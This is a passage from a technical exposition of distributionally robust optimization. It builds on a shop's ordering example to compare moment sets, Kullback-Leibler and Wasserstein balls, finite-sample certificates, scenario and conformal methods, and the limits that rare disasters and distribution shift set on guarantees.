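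The right-hand side expands to 81 − 1.8d + 0.01d², so the proof consists of the numbers 81, −1.8 and 0.01. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) gives the general version. For an order x, let r be √(σ² + (x − μ)²). The parabola is (d − x + r)²/(4r), and it proves that unmet demand averages at most (r − x + μ)/2. For an order of 115, r is 25.

A single distribution shows that no other order has a better guarantee. Suppose demand is 90 with probability 0.8 and 140 with probability 0.2, which gives the required mean and standard deviation. The order of 115 then earns 670 when demand is 90 and 920 when it is 140, for an average of exactly 720. Every other order between 90 and 140 also averages 720 under this distribution, and orders outside that range average less. *Time (in)consistency of multistage distributionally robust inventory models with moment constraints*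 (2013) recounts that Scarf found his solution by constructing a worst distribution and a dual proof with the same value.

The shop can also bound how much it loses by not knowing the distribution. If it knew each week's demand in advance, it would order exactly that amount and earn 8 per unit, or 800 on average. No order can earn more than 800 in expectation, so the order of 115 earns at most 80 less on average than the best order for the true distribution, whatever its shape.

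The normal model's order of 117 is almost the same as the order of 115. If demand is normal, ordering 115 earns about 0.2 less than ordering 117. Ordering 117 still earns 719.8 under the demand distribution that is worst for that order. The important difference is that this profit is 24 below the 744 that the normal model predicts, even though the mean and standard deviation are correct.

Wang, Glynn and Ye, whom Das and colleagues quote, consider worst cases such as Scarf's two-point distribution unrealistic and fear that a decision protected against them will do badly in more likely ones. Das and colleagues reply that the order quantity matters in practice, not the distribution. Scarf had already observed that his order quantities were close to those of a normal model for η between 0.05 and 0.95, though Wang, Glynn and Ye found larger differences when demand was exponential.

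At very high margins, the orders diverge. If a unit cost 0.10 instead of 2, the order would be 147 units under the normal model and 198 under Scarf's rule. Das and colleagues explain that, at every margin, Scarf's order is also optimal for a single distribution, a version of Student's t with infinite variance. The rule therefore sets stock as if extreme demand were much more common than in a normal model. This is wasteful if demand has light tails. In their simulations, however, mixing even a small share of a heavy-tailed distribution into a standard one was enough for the robust order to outperform the order that was optimal for the standard distribution.

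The certificate of 720 assumes that the mean and standard deviation are right. If the true mean is 80, the shop can't sell more than 80 units a week on average, so the order of 115 earns at most 10 × 80 − 230 = 570, and the certificate fails even though the dual proof is correct. To allow for this error, the shop could have assumed only that the mean is between 80 and 100. *A note on compact and σ-compact subsets of probability measures* (2023) proves that Scarf's rule remains optimal when the mean is only known to lie in an interval and the variance has an upper limit. The lowest mean is the worst for profit, so the shop would order 95 units and have a guarantee of 560. In this example, doubt about the mean costs 160 of guaranteed profit, compared with 24 for doubt about the shape of the distribution.

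### Moment sets

Scarf's ambiguity set is a moment set, which contains every distribution whose mean, variance or similar averages satisfy given conditions. Delage and Ye (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Under Moment Uncertainty with Application to Data-Driven Problems*, allow for errors in these averages when there are many uncertain quantities. They estimate a mean vector m and a covariance matrix S from data, then include every distribution Q with

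(E_Q[ξ] − m)ᵀS⁻¹(E_Q[ξ] − m) ≤ γ₁ and E_Q[(ξ − m)(ξ − m)ᵀ] ⪯ γ₂S.

The first condition keeps the true mean inside an ellipsoid around the estimate. The second limits the spread in every direction (A ⪯ B means that B − A has no negative eigenvalue). The analyst sets γ₁ and γ₂ based on how inaccurate the estimates might be, which depends on the amount of data.

The dual works like Scarf's parabola. It consists of a number a, a vector b and a matrix C without negative eigenvalues such that

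h(x, ξ) ≤ a + b·(ξ − m) + (ξ − m)ᵀC(ξ − m) for every possible ξ.

The expected loss is then at most a + √γ₁ √(bᵀSb) + γ₂ tr(CS) for every distribution in the set, where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. An error in the mean can add at most the second term, and the spread can add at most the third. For a wide range of loss functions, an efficient algorithm can find the decision and its dual together.

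By the parabola bound, the shop's order of 115 earns at least 760 + 8(d − 100) − 0.1(d − 100)² at any demand d. If the mean is exactly 100 and the variance is 400, it earns at least 760 − 40 = 720 on average, as before. If the mean may be off by up to 2 units (γ₁ = 0.01) and the average squared distance from 100 may be up to 10 percent larger (γ₂ = 1.1), the guarantee falls to 760 − 16 − 44 = 700.

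The formula is simpler for a constraint that is linear in the data. Kuhn and colleagues show that if the analyst knows the mean and covariance matrix, the safety margin is α times the standard deviation of the constraint's left-hand side, the same form as an ellipsoid's margin. To keep the risk of a violation below 1 percent for every distribution in the set, α has to be √99, or 9.95. A normal distribution would require only 2.33. The ellipsoid's factor of 3.03 was also much smaller, but it multiplied the largest possible errors instead of standard deviations and relied on the errors being independent.

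Very different distributions can have the same mean and covariance, and more data can't separate them if the set is defined only by those quantities. A thousand weeks of records might show that demand is almost never near 140, but the two-point distribution would stay in Scarf's set.

### Divergence balls

An analyst can make more use of the data by including only distributions close to the observed frequencies. Suppose the shop has recorded demands of 70, 90, 100, 110 and 130 in five weeks, which again have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The empirical distribution gives each a probability of 0.2. An order of 115 would have earned 470, 670, 770, 870 and 920 in those weeks, or 740 on average.

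A divergence compares two distributions one outcome at a time. If outcome i has probability pᵢ in the reference distribution P and qᵢ in another distribution Q, a φ-divergence is the sum of pᵢφ(qᵢ/pᵢ), where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. The best-known example is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

KL(Q, P) = Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ).

The KL divergence KL(Q, P) is zero if the distributions Q and P are the same and positive otherwise. The ball of radius θ around P contains every Q with KL(Q, P) ≤ θ.

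If hᵢ is the loss in outcome i, the dual for this ball is that for any λ > 0 and every Q in the ball,

E_Q[h] ≤ λθ + λ log Σ pᵢ exp(hᵢ/λ).

To derive the bound, let W be the distribution with probabilities proportional to pᵢ exp(hᵢ/λ). Expanding KL(Q, W) ≥ 0 gives the bound with KL(Q, P) in place of θ, and the bound itself follows because KL(Q, P) is at most θ. The best choice of λ makes the bound exact, and W is then the worst distribution. The dual proof therefore consists of a single number, λ. With a radius of 0.1, setting λ = 375 proves that the order of 115 earns at least 666. In the worst distribution, a demand of 70 has a probability of 0.37 instead of 0.2, and a demand of 130 has a probability of 0.11.

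Every distribution in this ball consists of the five recorded demands, possibly with different probabilities. A distribution that gives any probability to a demand of 95 has infinite divergence, because the reference probability in the denominator is zero. A continuous distribution, such as the normal, gives the five recorded values a total probability of zero, so it lies outside the ball however large the radius is. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017) point out in *Data-driven distributionally robust optimization using the Wasserstein metric* that if the true distribution is continuous, a Kullback-Leibler ball around data therefore contains it with probability zero. Exchanging Q and P in the formula doesn't help, because every member of the ball must then give each recorded value a positive probability, which no continuous distribution does. A certificate can still be valid when the true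 distribution lies outside its set, as happened with the ellipsoid, but that requires a separate argument.

The problem also arises with discrete data. In *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, Gao and Kleywegt (2016) consider scenarios made up of yes-or-no factors. Twenty such factors produce more than a million scenarios, and a ball around the data leaves out all those that have not yet occurred. An analyst can first smooth the data into a continuous reference distribution, but Gao and Kleywegt object that this estimate adds uncertainty. The ball may also become too large. Das and colleagues report that Blanchet and Murthy found that Kullback-Leibler balls around common continuous distributions can contain distributions with tails so heavy that the worst-case expected cost may be infinite.

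Some other divergences, such as total variation, do allow new outcomes, but the worst distribution adds at most one, which is the worst outcome on the analyst's list of possibilities. Suppose a tenth of the probability may move anywhere on this list. In the worst distribution, it moves from the week with a demand of 130 to the lowest demand on the list. The order of 115 then has a guarantee of 625 if that lowest demand is zero, and 675 if it is 50. The guarantee therefore depends on how low the analyst's list goes, and the data may provide no basis for choosing this.

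### Wasserstein balls

A divergence takes no account of how far apart two outcomes are, so a demand of 131 differs from 130 as much as a demand of 5,000 does. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance over which probability has to move to turn one distribution into another:

W(Q, P) = min E[‖ξ − ζ‖],

where the minimum is over all joint distributions in which ξ follows Q and ζ follows P. If every recorded demand had been 4 units lower, the distance would be 4. The radius ε of a Wasserstein ball has the same unit as the data, which makes it easier to interpret than a divergence of 0.1.

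Gao and Kleywegt use photographs to illustrate the difference between Kullback-Leibler divergence and Wasserstein distance. They describe each picture by its histogram, the share of pixels at each of 256 levels of grey. A faded photograph has a histogram slightly squeezed towards the middle, so most pixels are still close to their true level. Gao and Kleywegt compare the faded photograph with the true picture and with one that is too dark to make out. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the faded photograph is 5.05 for the true picture and 2.33 for the dark one, while the Wasserstein distance is 30.7 for the true picture and 84.0 for the dark one. A Kullback-Leibler ball around the faded photograph that is large enough to contain the true picture therefore also contains the dark one, whereas a Wasserstein ball can contain the true picture without containing the dark one.

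With N data points ξᵢ, the dual for a Wasserstein ball is that for any λ ≥ 0 and every Q in the ball,

E_Q[h(x, ξ)] ≤ λε + (1/N) Σᵢ sup over ξ of (h(x, ξ) − λ‖ξ − ξᵢ‖).

If probability moves from ξᵢ to ξ, the loss at ξ is at most λ times the distance moved plus the i-th supremum. The average distance is at most ε, so averaging over all the moves gives the bound. The best λ again makes the bound exact under mild conditions.

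The bound simplifies if the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, a property called Lipschitz continuity. With λ = L, moving from a data point ξᵢ to ξ increases the loss by at most λ‖ξ − ξᵢ‖, the amount subtracted, so each supremum equals the loss at the data point. The worst-case expected loss is therefore at most the average loss on the data plus εL. The shop's profit changes by at most 10 per unit of demand, so with a radius of ε = 5, the order of 115 has an expected profit of at least 740 − 5 × 10 = 690. The expected profit is exactly 690 if the demand of 70 falls to 45 and the others stay the same.

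For losses without such a simple bound, earlier methods searched for the worst distribution but could not guarantee finding it. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn showed that if the loss is the maximum of finitely many concave functions, a finite convex problem, often a linear one, gives the exact worst-case value. Gao and Kleywegt extended the duality result to any reference distribution. They also showed that when the reference distribution comes from finitely many data points, an ordinary robust problem can approximate the distributionally robust one as closely as desired.

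A Wasserstein ball allows very large moves if they are rare enough. With a radius of 5, it includes a distribution with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a demand of 5,000. This does little harm to a shop whose profit is linear in demand. But if a loss grows with the square of the data, rarer and larger moves can increase the expected loss without limit, so the worst case is infinite for any positive radius. A version of the distance that averages squared distances avoids this problem.

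### Which distributions each set contains

For the order of 115, the moment set guarantees 720, the Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.1 guarantees 666, and the Wasserstein ball of radius 5 guarantees 690. Each ball's guarantee depends on its radius, so these numbers don't show which set is better. Comparing the distributions each set protects against is more useful. In the table, the moment set requires a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and both balls are centred on the five recorded weeks.

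| Possible true distribution of demand | Moment set | Kullback-Leibler ball | Wasserstein ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 with probability 0.8, 140 with probability 0.2 | Inside | Outside | Outside |
| Normal, mean 100, standard deviation 20 | Inside | Outside | Inside |
| The five recorded values, but 70 has probability 0.35 and the others share the rest equally | Outside | Inside | Outside |
| Each recorded value lower by 4 | Outside | Outside | Inside |
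| As recorded, but 130 loses a probability of 0.001 to a demand of 5,000 | Outside | Outside | Inside |
| Each recorded value lower by 20 | Outside | Outside | Outside |

A moment set is suitable when someone knows the averages well but little about the distribution's shape, for example from a summary that reports only means and variances. A divergence ball suits a fixed list of outcomes, each observed often enough to estimate its probability. A Wasserstein ball is more appropriate if the recorded values themselves may be inaccurate or new values are likely.

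None of the three sets protects the shop in the last row, where the mean has fallen to 80. A Wasserstein ball of radius 20 would, because the distance between two distributions is never less than the distance between their means. But the guarantee would be only 540, and no one can tell from the data whether such a fall is coming.

### Robustness as a penalty

The radius-times-slope bound resembles regularization, a common machine learning technique. Developers often fit a model by minimizing its average error plus a penalty on the size of its coefficients, because models with large coefficients tend to do worse on new data. Kuhn and colleagues note that many popular penalties can be interpreted as protection against an ambiguity set, which helps explain why they work.

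Suppose a model predicts demand as a weighted sum of two inputs, and the loss is the absolute error of the prediction. If the inputs move by a distance of ε on average, the average loss rises by at most ε times the length of the weight vector. The worst-case loss is therefore at most the average loss on the data plus this penalty. If the two inputs were almost equal throughout the data, weights of 3 and 4 fit about as well as weights of 300 and −293, because both pairs add up to 7. With ε = 0.1, the penalty is 0.5 for the first model and 42 for the second. The penalty rules out the second model, which relies on the same kind of cancellation as the antenna that worked only on paper.

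Divergence balls lead to a penalty on variation instead. The derivation is shortest for the modified χ² divergence, which is the sum of (qᵢ − pᵢ)²/pᵢ. Let h̄ be the average loss under P. The difference between the expected losses under Q and P is Σ(qᵢ − pᵢ)(hᵢ − h̄). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of the divergence times the standard deviation of the loss under P. The worst-case expected loss in a ball of radius θ is at most the average loss plus √θ standard deviations, with equality if the ball is small enough that no probability would have to become negative.

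The shop's profits over the five weeks have a standard deviation of 160. With θ = 0.2, the guarantee is 740 − 0.447 × 160 = 668. This is close to the 666 from the Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.1, because the Kullback-Leibler divergence is about half the χ² divergence for small differences.

The two penalties can lead to different decisions. On the recorded data, every order from 110 to 130 units averages a profit of 740, but the standard deviation rises from 150 at 110 units to 200 at 130. The Kullback-Leibler guarantee is therefore higher for smaller orders in this range, rising from 666 to 670 if the shop orders 110 units instead of 115. The Wasserstein guarantee is 690 for every order in this range, because the slope is always 10, so the penalty lowers the guaranteed profit but doesn't change which orders are best.

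Developers usually set the strength of a penalty by testing several values on data held back from training. This can produce a good model, but good results in these tests do not make the average loss plus the penalty a certificate. To treat that sum as a certificate, the developer needs a reason to believe the corresponding radius is large enough, and a finite sample can provide one only under further assumptions.

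## What can a finite sample guarantee?

The shop's Wasserstein ball of radius 5 guarantees an expected profit of 690 if the ball contains the true distribution of demand. Five recorded weeks can be unrepresentative by chance, so no calculation on them can establish with certainty that it does. A sample can only support a statement about how often a method of building certificates succeeds.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn make this statement precise. Let P* be the distribution that produced the N data points, x̂ the decision an analyst computes from them, and Ĵ the certificate, which is the worst-case expected loss of x̂ over the ambiguity set. The out-of-sample performance of x̂ is its expected loss on a new case, E_P*[h(x̂, ξ)]. The reliability of the certificate is

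Prob(E_P*[h(x̂, ξ)] ≤ Ĵ),

where the probability is over the draw of the data, which determine both x̂ and Ĵ. Imagine a thousand shops that face the same demand distribution. Each collects its own data and computes its own certificate with a reliability of 95 percent. About 950 of the certificates will be true. Any one shop's certificate is either true or false, and the shop can't tell which from its own data.

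### A proof in three steps

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove that an analyst can reach any reliability 1 − β below 100 percent by choosing the radius of a Wasserstein ball before seeing the data.

The first step is a 2015 theorem by Fournier and Guillin that bounds how far the empirical distribution P̂ is likely to be from P*. If the radius ε is large enough, the ball around P̂ contains P* with probability at least 1 − β.

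The second step needs no statistics. If the ball contains P*, then for every decision at once, the worst expected loss in the ball is at least the expected loss under P*.

In the third step, the analyst applies this to x̂, whose worst-case expected loss is Ĵ. The out-of-sample performance of x̂ is therefore at most Ĵ whenever the ball contains P*. The ball contains P* with probability at least 1 − β, which proves the theorem.

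The second step keeps the optimizer's curse from doing harm here, because the bound covers all decisions simultaneously, including whichever one looks better in the data than it really is.

The first step assumes that the data are independent draws from P* and that the decision will also face P*. Twelve weeks of ice cream sales from a single hot summer violate both assumptions. The hot weather affected sales in every week, so the data contain less information than twelve independent draws, and sales the next winter will follow a different distribution.

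The other assumption is that P* has light tails, meaning that the expected value of exp(‖ξ‖ᵃ) is finite for some exponent a greater than 1. Bounded and normally distributed data meet this condition. It fails for lognormal and Student's t distributions, which economists often use for incomes and financial returns. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out that heavy tails also affect ordinary averages, which may not converge to the expected loss.

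The tails matter for a practical reason as well. If the data have m dimensions, with m greater than 2, and N is large enough, the radius is

ε = (ln(c₁/β) / (c₂N))^(1/m).

The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on m, a and the expected value of exp(‖ξ‖ᵃ). To calculate the radius, an analyst must therefore bound the tails of an unknown distribution.

### Why the safe radius shrinks so slowly

Raising the confidence level requires little extra data, because β appears in the formula only inside a logarithm. Shrinking the radius takes far more data when the dimension is high. In ten dimensions, the radius shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/10), so halving it takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much data. In twenty dimensions, it takes more than a million times as much. With one-dimensional data, the exponent is −1/2, so four times as much is enough.

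The rate is slow because covering a high-dimensional space closely takes many points. Turning P* into the empirical distribution requires moving all the probability to the recorded points, so the Wasserstein distance is at least the average distance from a new case to the nearest recorded one. Halving the spacing between points takes twice as many points on a line, but 1,024 times as many in ten dimensions.

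Extra knowledge about the distribution can help. Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos (2023), in *Structured Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, consider data whose components are independent, such as disturbances on separate robots. With ten such components, the analyst can combine ten one-dimensional balls instead of building one ten-dimensional ball. The radius of each ball shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/2). Because the components are independent, the confidence levels multiply, so each ball needs about 99.5 percent confidence for 95 percent overall. If a storm can hit all the robots together, the disturbances are not independent, and the combined set may not contain the true distribution.

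### Protecting the losses that matter

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions equals the largest difference in expected value among all functions with a slope of at most 1. A ball that contains P* therefore protects against sampling error in every such function, including many that are irrelevant to the decision. A certificate requires this protection only for the losses of the decisions under consideration.

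Suppose the shop commits to ordering 115 units before it collects any data. Its weekly profit will be between −230, if nobody buys anything, and 920. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded quantities, the average profit over N weeks exceeds the expected profit by more than

1,150 × √(ln(1/β) / (2N))

with probability at most β. For 100 weeks and β = 5 percent, this margin is 141. The Wasserstein guarantee falls by 10 for each unit of radius, so a radius of 14.1 gives a certificate with at least 95 percent reliability. Four times as many weeks would halve the radius. A chain that sells ten products has ten-dimensional demand data, but its profit is still a single number, so four times the data would halve its radius too.

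In reality, the shop chooses its order after looking at the data, so the bound has to hold for every order it might choose. To cover a thousand candidate orders with the same range of profits, the shop replaces ln(1/β) with ln(1,000/β), which increases the margin by a factor of only 1.8.

Extending this idea to infinitely many decisions and general losses took several years. Gao recounts in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* that Blanchet and co-authors first showed that a radius of order N^(−1/2) is sufficient in the limit of infinite data, while others proved finite-sample results for special cases such as linear regression. Gao's theorem covers finite samples and a broad class of losses. With a radius of about N^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors, the true expected loss of every decision is at most its worst-case expected loss plus a remainder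 of about 1/N. The robust objective is roughly the average loss plus a penalty, which is the radius times a measure of how sensitive the loss is to changes in the data. Gao shows that the same measure controls the sampling error, so a penalty of this form can offset that error.

This faster rate requires stronger assumptions. In the version with the ordinary Wasserstein distance, the expected value of exp(a‖ξ‖²) must be finite for some positive a, so the tails must be about as light as those of a normal distribution. The theorem of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn allows somewhat heavier tails. Also, because of the remainder, the worst-case value alone is not quite a certificate.

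Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, prove a bound without the remainder. With high probability, the worst-case value is at least the true expected loss for all the decisions at once, again with a radius of order N^(−1/2). They assume that the possible data lie in a bounded region and that the losses are twice differentiable, with derivatives that are bounded and don't change too abruptly. Every loss must also vary with the data. Their result doesn't cover the shop's problem, because the shop's profit has a kink where demand equals the order.

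The ball's radius has an upper limit as well as a lower one. If the ball is so large that all the probability can move to the most harmful outcome, the worst case no longer depends on the data. For the shop, where recorded demand averages 100, a radius of 100 would be enough to move all of that demand to zero.

Both results use, or allow, a distance that averages squared movements. A ball built with this distance is smaller than an ordinary Wasserstein ball of the same radius, but Li and Mao (2022) warn in *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* that it contains only distributions with finite variance. It therefore leaves out the heavy-tailed distributions that an investor may have most reason to fear.

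In *From Data to Decisions* (2021), Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show which method is best in one setting. They assume that the data can take only finitely many values, and they require the probability of a false certificate to fall at least as fast as e^(−rN) as the sample size N grows. Among all methods that work from the observed frequencies P̂ and meet this requirement, distributionally robust optimization over the set of distributions Q with KL(P̂, Q) ≤ r gives the lowest certificates. The order of P̂ and Q matters, because this set includes distributions that give positive probability to outcomes not yet observed. The result is a strong argument for the robust approach, but it depends on requiring that rate. For a fixed r, the set doesn't shrink around the observed frequencies as N grows, so it gives more protection than an analyst needs if 95 percent reliability at every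 sample size is enough.

### A portfolio experiment

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn tested their method on a simulated market with ten assets. Average yearly returns rise from 3 percent for the first asset to 30 percent for the tenth, and the risk rises with them. All returns are normally distributed and share a common market factor. The investor wants to minimize the expected loss plus ten times the average loss in the worst 20 percent of cases. For samples of 30, 300 and 3,000 past returns, they computed the robust portfolios for a range of radii and repeated this 200 times with new data. Because they had specified the true distribution, they could calculate each portfolio's exact out-of-sample performance.

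As the radius grew, performance improved up to a critical radius and then deteriorated. Reliability never fell, and it rose sharply towards 100 percent near the same critical radius. The best-performing portfolios were therefore close to the point where the certificates became trustworthy. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn saw this in all their simulations but could not prove that it had to happen.

As the radius grew, the portfolios also moved towards equal weights, with a tenth of the money in each asset. An error in one asset's return changes the portfolio's return by the error times the asset's weight. The objective counts each loss once in the average and up to 10/0.2 = 50 times more if it falls in the worst fifth of cases. The worst-case objective is therefore the objective on the data plus a penalty of 51 times the radius times the largest weight. With a radius of 0.01, the penalty is 0.51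 for a portfolio with everything in one asset and 0.051 for an equally weighted one. When the radius is very large, meaning that the investor has almost no trust in the data, the penalty outweighs anything in the data, and equal weights minimize it by making the largest weight as small as possible.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give three reasons why the theorem's radius was too conservative for practical use. Calculating c₁ and c₂ from Fournier and Guillin's proof makes the ball larger than necessary. A certificate can be true even if P* lies outside the ball. The formula also ignores any information in the data about a suitable radius. They therefore recommend tuning the radius on the data.

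One way to choose the radius is cross-validation. The analyst splits the data into five parts, computes portfolios with many different radii from four of them, and finds the radius whose portfolio does best on the fifth. The analyst repeats this with each part held out, averages the five radii, and uses that average to compute the final portfolio from all the data. In the experiment, radii chosen this way shrank roughly in proportion to N^(−1/2), so going from 30 to 3,000 data points reduced them by about 90 percent. The theorem's rate for ten dimensions allows a reduction of only 37 percent.

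But the theorem doesn't apply to a tuned radius. Its first step needs a ball large enough to contain P* with probability 1 − β, and cross-validation selects the radius for good performance instead. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn found that optimizing performance can sacrifice reliability. They also tried tuning for reliability directly. They resampled the original data 50 times with replacement and took the smallest radius whose certificate held on the left-out data in the desired share of resamples. The actual reliability was noticeably higher than the targets of 90 and 75 percent. This result is encouraging, but it isn't a proof, and it comes from one market with normal returns and independent data.

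*First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization* (Villuendas, Besançon and Malick, 2026) reports similar behaviour in other problems, namely assigning traffic to roads and connecting a network at the lowest cost. Decisions based on the average loss over the data did worse on new data than predicted, while robust decisions did better than predicted.

An analyst can tune the radius and still have a formal guarantee by setting some data aside. The tuning can be as elaborate as the analyst likes, as long as it never uses the reserved data. Because the decision is fixed before it is evaluated on those data, Hoeffding's inequality applies. If the shop settles on 115 units and then tests this order on 400 reserved weeks, it can subtract 70 from the average profit to get a certificate with 95 percent reliability. The drawback is that the shop can't use the reserved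 weeks to choose the order.

### The scenario approach

The certificates so far concern an expected loss. For constraints, the scenario approach is simpler and needs no ball. The analyst draws N scenarios at random and solves the ordinary problem, enforcing the constraints only for those scenarios. Calafiore and Campi introduced the method in the 2000s, and Campi and Garatti proved its sharpest guarantee in 2008.

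Ben-Tal and Nemirovski rejected lists of scenarios because protecting against every member of an uncertainty set would require far too many of them. The scenario approach instead allows a small share of future scenarios to violate the constraints, and bounds that share.

The argument relies on convexity. In a convex problem with d decision variables, at most d of the sampled constraints determine the solution, and removing any of the others leaves it unchanged. (This assumes that the problem always has exactly one solution.) Suppose we draw N + 1 scenarios and set one aside at random to represent a future scenario. The solution computed from the other N can violate its constraint only if it is one of the at most d scenarios that determine the solution to the problem with all N + 1. So the average probability of a violation is at most d/(N + 1).

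This is an average over samples, and an unlucky sample could do worse. Campi and Garatti showed that the probability of drawing a sample whose solution has a violation probability above ε is at most

Σ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i from 0 to d − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios out of N. This is the chance that an event of probability ε happens fewer than d times in N trials. To keep it below β, it is enough to draw

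N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d)

scenarios. With 10 variables, a permitted violation probability of 5 percent and a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁶, this comes to 40 × (13.8 + 10), or 953 scenarios. The exact sum needs only 643. Neither number depends on how many uncertain quantities there are or on the shape of their distribution, and there is no assumption about tails.

The guarantee has two probabilities because two things can go wrong. With probability 10⁻⁶, the sample is so misleading that the bound is false. Otherwise, up to 5 percent of future scenarios can still violate a constraint, and the bound doesn't limit the size of the violation. Engineers often generate the scenarios with a simulator, which makes 953 of them easy to obtain, but the guarantee then applies only to the simulator's distribution.

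### Conformal sets

The same symmetry argument underlies conformal prediction, a method that attaches a range to any forecast. Suppose a shop has a forecasting program and has recorded the size of its errors in 99 weeks that were not used to build it. If all orderings of these weeks and the next one are equally likely, a property called exchangeability, the next error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. There is therefore at least a 90 percent chance that it is no larger than the 90th smallest recorded error. If that recorded error is 22 units and the forecast is 100, the shop can use 78 to 122 as its uncertainty set. An order of 95 units then earns at least 10 × 78 − 190 = 590 next week with probability at least 90 percent.

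Exchangeability is a slightly weaker assumption than independence, and the guarantee holds however bad the forecasting program is, because a bad program just produces a wide range. But the 90 percent guarantee is marginal, which means it is an average over all the cases in which someone might use the method. Suppose 90 percent of a clinic's patients are adults and 10 percent are children. A range that covers 95 percent of the adults and 45 percent of the children has exactly 90 percent coverage overall. A conditional guarantee would require 90 percent coverage for the children separately.

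The 90 percent is also an average over the data sets that could have been recorded. For any one set of 99 errors, the true coverage typically differs from 90 percent by about 3 percentage points. The scenario approach accounts for this variation with its second probability, and Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's notion of reliability does the same for expected losses. All of these guarantees apply to cases taken together and may not hold for a particular type of case.

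Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Conformal-DRO*, use conformal sets to build an ambiguity set for a harder problem, in which each individual has a separate distribution of outcomes. For example, two patients with identical records may respond differently to a drug because of unmeasured biological factors. The doctor observes only one outcome per patient, so even with unlimited data the doctor could learn only the average of the patients' distributions, not the next patient's.

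A conformal set nevertheless limits the next patient's outcome distribution. If the set misses the next outcome with probability at most 2 percent, then the share of the patient's distribution that lies outside the set averages at most 2 percent over patients. By Markov's inequality, this share exceeds 10 percent for at most one patient in five. So with probability at least 80 percent, the next patient's distribution belongs to the ambiguity set of all distributions with at most 10 percent of their probability outside the conformal set. In that case, if a treatment costs at most 100 for outcomes inside the conformal set and at most 500 for those outside, its expected cost for that patient is at most 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 500 = 140. Zhang and Zhu tighten the bound by combining several nested sets.

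This certificate concerns an individual's distribution, but its 80 percent guarantee is marginal, meaning that it averages over the recorded data, the patients' records and their unmeasured differences. The certificate may therefore fail much more often for some kinds of patient. It also requires a limit on the cost outside the set, because otherwise the worst case may be infinite.

In a simulated inventory problem with a hidden event that changed demand, Zhang and Zhu's certificates held in every case, against a target of 80 percent. This caution considerably raised regret, the gap between a decision's result and the best result attainable had the truth been known. Their best version had an average regret of 1.32, compared with 0.85 for an ordinary stochastic program that used the exact average distribution. The stochastic program's predicted cost was still high enough in 80.4 percent of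 cases, so it also met the target in this experiment, although nothing guaranteed that it would.

Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, aim for a conditional guarantee. They start from a fitted model that predicts a full distribution for each context, then use separate data to check its percentiles. If outcomes in some context fall below the model's 10th percentile 20 percent of the time, the method shifts the prediction, and the ambiguity set around it, to correct this. The analysis holds at a fixed context and for the given fitted model, but it assumes a bound on the error of the estimated correction in that context. Getting such a bound requires knowing how smoothly the correction varies between contexts, or its mathematical form. Zhou and colleagues state that their coverage, unlike conformal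 coverage, depends on assumptions about the distribution.

### What no sample can exclude

An event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 74 percent chance of not occurring in 300 independent draws, because 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74. If the event does not occur in 300 draws, an analyst can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that its probability is below 1 percent. Concluding with the same confidence that the probability is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 draws without an occurrence.

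This gap can cause an arbitrarily large error in an estimate of expected loss. Suppose the event causes a loss of a million. It then adds 1,000 to the expected loss, but three quarters of all samples of 300 do not include it. If the event is a hundred times rarer and the loss a hundred times larger, it still adds 1,000, but 99.7 percent of samples do not include it.

Bahadur and Savage turned this observation into an impossibility theorem in 1956. Suppose a method produces certificates that bound the expected loss with 95 percent reliability for every distribution with a finite mean. Mixing a disaster into a harmless distribution can raise the expected loss above a billion, even if the disaster is so rare that 99.9 percent of samples don't contain it. The method's bound must then exceed a billion in at least 95 percent of samples from the mixture. Almost all of these samples look like samples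 from the harmless distribution, so the bound must also exceed a billion at least 94.9 percent of the time when there is no disaster. The same argument works for any number in place of a billion and for arbitrarily rare disasters, so the bound must be infinite at least 95 percent of the time, which makes the method useless.

More data don't help, because a sample of any size can miss a sufficiently rare disaster. Every finite certificate for an expected loss relies on an assumption that rules such disasters out. Hoeffding's inequality requires a known range of losses, Azizian and colleagues assume a bounded region, and Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn require the constants that describe the tails. Conformal sets and the scenario approach avoid the theorem differently, by bounding how often things go wrong but not how much is lost when they do. The assumption is harmless in a business with a known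 maximum loss, such as a shop that can lose at most what it paid for its stock. An earthquake insurer or a bank with borrowed money must get the limit from a source other than the sample.

### When the future differs from the data

All of these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the data, or are at least exchangeable with the data. A larger Wasserstein ball can allow for distribution shift, in which the distribution that produced the data differs from the one in which the decision will be used.

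Let P′ be the distribution the decision will meet, and suppose its distance from P* is at most ρ. The Wasserstein distance obeys the triangle inequality, so a detour can't be shorter than the direct route:

W(P′, P̂) ≤ W(P′, P*) + W(P*, P̂).

The first term on the right is at most ρ. The second is the sampling error, which is at most ε with probability 1 − β. A ball of radius ε + ρ therefore contains P′ with probability at least 1 − β, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

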